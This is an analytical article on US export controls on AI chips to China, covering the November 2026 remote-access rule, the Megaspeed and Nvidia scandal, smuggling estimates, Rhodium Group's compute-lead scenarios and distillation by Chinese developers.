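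| Step | Framing it mainly rested on |
|---|---|
| First controls, October 2022, and revision, October 2023 | Military threat and surveillance; keeping the largest possible lead |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Keeping frontier AI in the United States and among close allies |
| Withdrawal of that rule, May 2025 | Dominance through exports |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Military threat |
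| H20 sales, July–August 2025 | Keeping China dependent; trade bargaining |
| H200 sales, December 2025–January 2026 | American jobs and revenue; keeping customers |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Military threat, hacking and disinformation |

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's H100 chips could rent thousands of them in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blocked most of this remote access with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

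Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s could do roughly half the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The threshold is therefore high enough for small companies and university projects but too low for frontier training.

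Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as one if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster across buildings. A Chinese customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but would struggle to use them for a single training run. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next.

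*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is high. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters if they report what they ship. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

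BIS justifies these controls by the danger that rivals will use advanced AI for weapons, cyberattacks and "weaponized disinformation". Limits on computing power address weapons and cyberattacks better than disinformation, since a persuasive chatbot needs relatively little computing power.

The rule also changed who was in charge. The bureau's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own rules, and the wording suggests that Commerce had lost an argument. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect. But BIS had done the same in October 2022, so skipping it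 isn't evidence of a new sense of emergency.

The rule may also have left a large gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Its former head, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with NVIDIA. American officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some of the chips on to China and that Huang has links to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed says that it conducted "lawful business" and that Huang left in August 2025. China calls the spying claims groundless, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked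 to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police, according to an official statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

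According to leaks in November 2026, Jensen Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, and he resigned at the board's request. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a 2 December study of American technology controls, summarises what came next. Reports said that Commerce had paused its investigation after NVIDIA's general counsel contacted BIS, and had put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months although Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted it to act. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

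BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. The same day, NVIDIA's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Trump, who had called for his return the day before, said that according to the attorney general nothing showed Huang had broken the law, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

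Congress questioned Jensen Huang in early December. He maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China and said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). After 11 hours he conceded that some NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, but his defence is that the company didn't know (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). His denial about Megaspeed and his later concession could both be true if the chips reached China by other routes.

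At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that losing the AI race "is not an option". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of raising profits by putting national security at risk. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records both speeches. Warren also wants to rein in AI development at home, so two senators who disagree about regulation can use the same framing to demand tighter chip controls.

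The scandal probably affected when the remote-access rule appeared and which department won, rather than causing the rule itself. BIS released the rule within days of Huang's resignation, but it runs to 132 pages, which officials are unlikely to have written in a week, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same subject in January. The scandal also blurred the legal difference between shipping restricted chips to China without a licence, which was clearly illegal, and renting them to Chinese customers abroad, which was widely thought to be allowed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about past rentals "contestable".

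### How many chips get through

The debate over chip smuggling is now about how much of it there is. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. Nanos and colleagues think restricted NVIDIA chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips.

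Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so one that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Price is a better clue, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines and about right for AI servers.

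Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public data at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be around 220,000 chips, or roughly a quarter of their total. The rest of the estimate depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Some of the expensive servers may also have carried H200s that the US government had licensed. The public figures are therefore good evidence of a large flow of AI servers through Southeast Asia, but they can't show how much of it was illegal.

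The November rule has already disrupted this trade. NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, banks paused loans, and data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Senators have proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track chips after sale, which would address smuggling more directly than another list of countries.

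### The lead before self-improvement, and the case for selling

Rhodium Group says the argument over export controls is about recursive self-improvement. Full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, isn't possible yet but may be close. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think the first country to reach it could gain a decisive lead. AI systems would then do the research, and a country with more compute could run more of them and test more ideas. On this view, a chip that reaches China in 2027 does more harm than one that arrived in 2023.

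Some supporters of chip controls also want American companies to develop frontier models more slowly, because they consider self-improving AI dangerous. They argue that the United States can safely allow this only if China slows down too, and that chip controls can slow China without its agreement.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, nine times the compute gives three times the speed. American companies could then work at half their full pace and still be 50 percent faster than Chinese ones. With only three times the compute, the same slowdown would leave them about 13 percent slower.

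In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that slows both sides, because China won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. This use of controls is hard to combine with using them to keep the largest possible lead, because a threat works as a bargaining tool only if Washington is prepared to withdraw it.

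Huang and others who want to sell more chips regard self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. They expect strict controls to lead China to make its own chips sooner, and sales to keep it dependent on American technology. Both camps have money at stake, since NVIDIA wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

Some evidence supports the claim about self-reliance. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expect a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic processors. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already run many existing models. Tao also reports that SMIC, China's largest chip maker, raised its capacity by about 10 percent in a year, but that figure covers all chips and is a poor guide to the production of advanced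 ones. One of the analysts says China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines.

Selling chips to China can keep it dependent only if it buys them, and this is the weak point in the case for selling. Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022 and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. The companies had wanted the chips, so sales might have slowed domestic suppliers, but the government was willing to give up computing power to prevent that.

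Chip sales can also fail to spread American AI models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that the data centres that secure America's lead in chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a way to reach customers. A country can buy American processors, run a free Chinese model on them and depend on the United States only for hardware.

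### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on whether China succeeds in making many more chips of its own.

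| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese output stays weak | US lead in 2030 if Chinese output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Rhodium estimates that under the strict policy the lead starts at sixfold in 2027, so enforcement doubles the lead that year. By 2030, the lead depends as much on Chinese factories' output as on American policy. Strict enforcement more than triples the lead if Chinese output is weak, but raises it by only two-thirds if output is strong.

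These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. In the case that favours him most, strict controls make China's chip industry succeed while sales keep it weak, and both policies lead to a fivefold advantage in 2030. By Rhodium's figures, a backlash could therefore cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but couldn't make the controls worse than selling. The comparison leaves out NVIDIA's lost revenue, Chinese retaliation with rare earths and anything that happens after 2030, when a strong Chinese industry could begin to export.

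The transactional policy has an advantage that the ratios don't measure. Renting out computing power through American cloud providers would give Washington more control than selling H200s outright, because the providers can monitor their customers and cut them off. But Washington would have to be willing to cut customers off, and the delay over Megaspeed shows how trade talks can interfere.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree. China would keep pursuing self-reliance, and the United States would get neither the full lead nor the full revenue.

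### Why a compute gap is not a capability gap

In November 2026 Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated that the United States had about seven times as much compute as China, but that its leading laboratories were only six to nine months ahead. The two figures are consistent if training compute grows fourfold a year and better software quadruples its effect over the same period. Effective compute then grows sixteenfold a year, and a company with a seventh of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level in about eight months.

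This calculation assumes that both countries use the same software methods and devote the same share of their compute to their best models. On those assumptions, Rhodium's ratios translate into surprisingly similar delays:

| US lead in compute | China's delay |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 months |
| 5-fold | 7 months |
| 7-fold | 8 months |
| 12-fold | 11 months |
| 17-fold | 12 months |

Doubling the compute gap adds only three months to the lead. That is a small benefit from a policy that angers both China and Southeast Asia, unless those three months come at a decisive moment. The estimate would also no longer hold if AI took over AI research, because extra compute would then produce better software as well as bigger models. The value of export controls therefore depends largely on how soon AI can improve itself, which the two camps disagree about.

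National totals also don't show how countries divide their compute. Suppose American companies have 70 units, split equally among five laboratories that each use half for customers. Each laboratory has 7 left for research. If China has 10 units and puts 8 into a single project, that project has more compute than any American laboratory has for research. Parrack considers this objection. China would have to take compute away from its own companies and their customers, but an American government might find it hard to make rivals such as OpenAI and Google pool theirs in response.

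Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, in which they send a leading model a very large number of questions and train their own model to imitate its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 that summer, Fedasiuk (2026) was among those who argued for a tougher response, in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*.

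Distillation is a shortcut for the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason, program and use tools, but it can't replace the earlier stages. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 words or word fragments, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the first stage of training its V3 model. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

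Chip controls do almost nothing to prevent distillation, because a copier needs only an account to collect a model's answers. AI companies can close suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but any answer they sell to an honest customer could also help train a competitor's model. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, Ahmed (2026) cited both export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

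Comparing the best models also doesn't show how many people can use them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a shortage of resources and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most capable model. One of the analysts Tao quotes thinks China could match or beat the United States at making AI affordable, but even affordable AI needs computing power to run. The United States has seven times China's compute and a quarter of its population, which gives it about 28 times as much compute per person, although its data centres also serve customers abroad. A shortage of chips could therefore hold back everyday use in China even if its best model were as good as America's.
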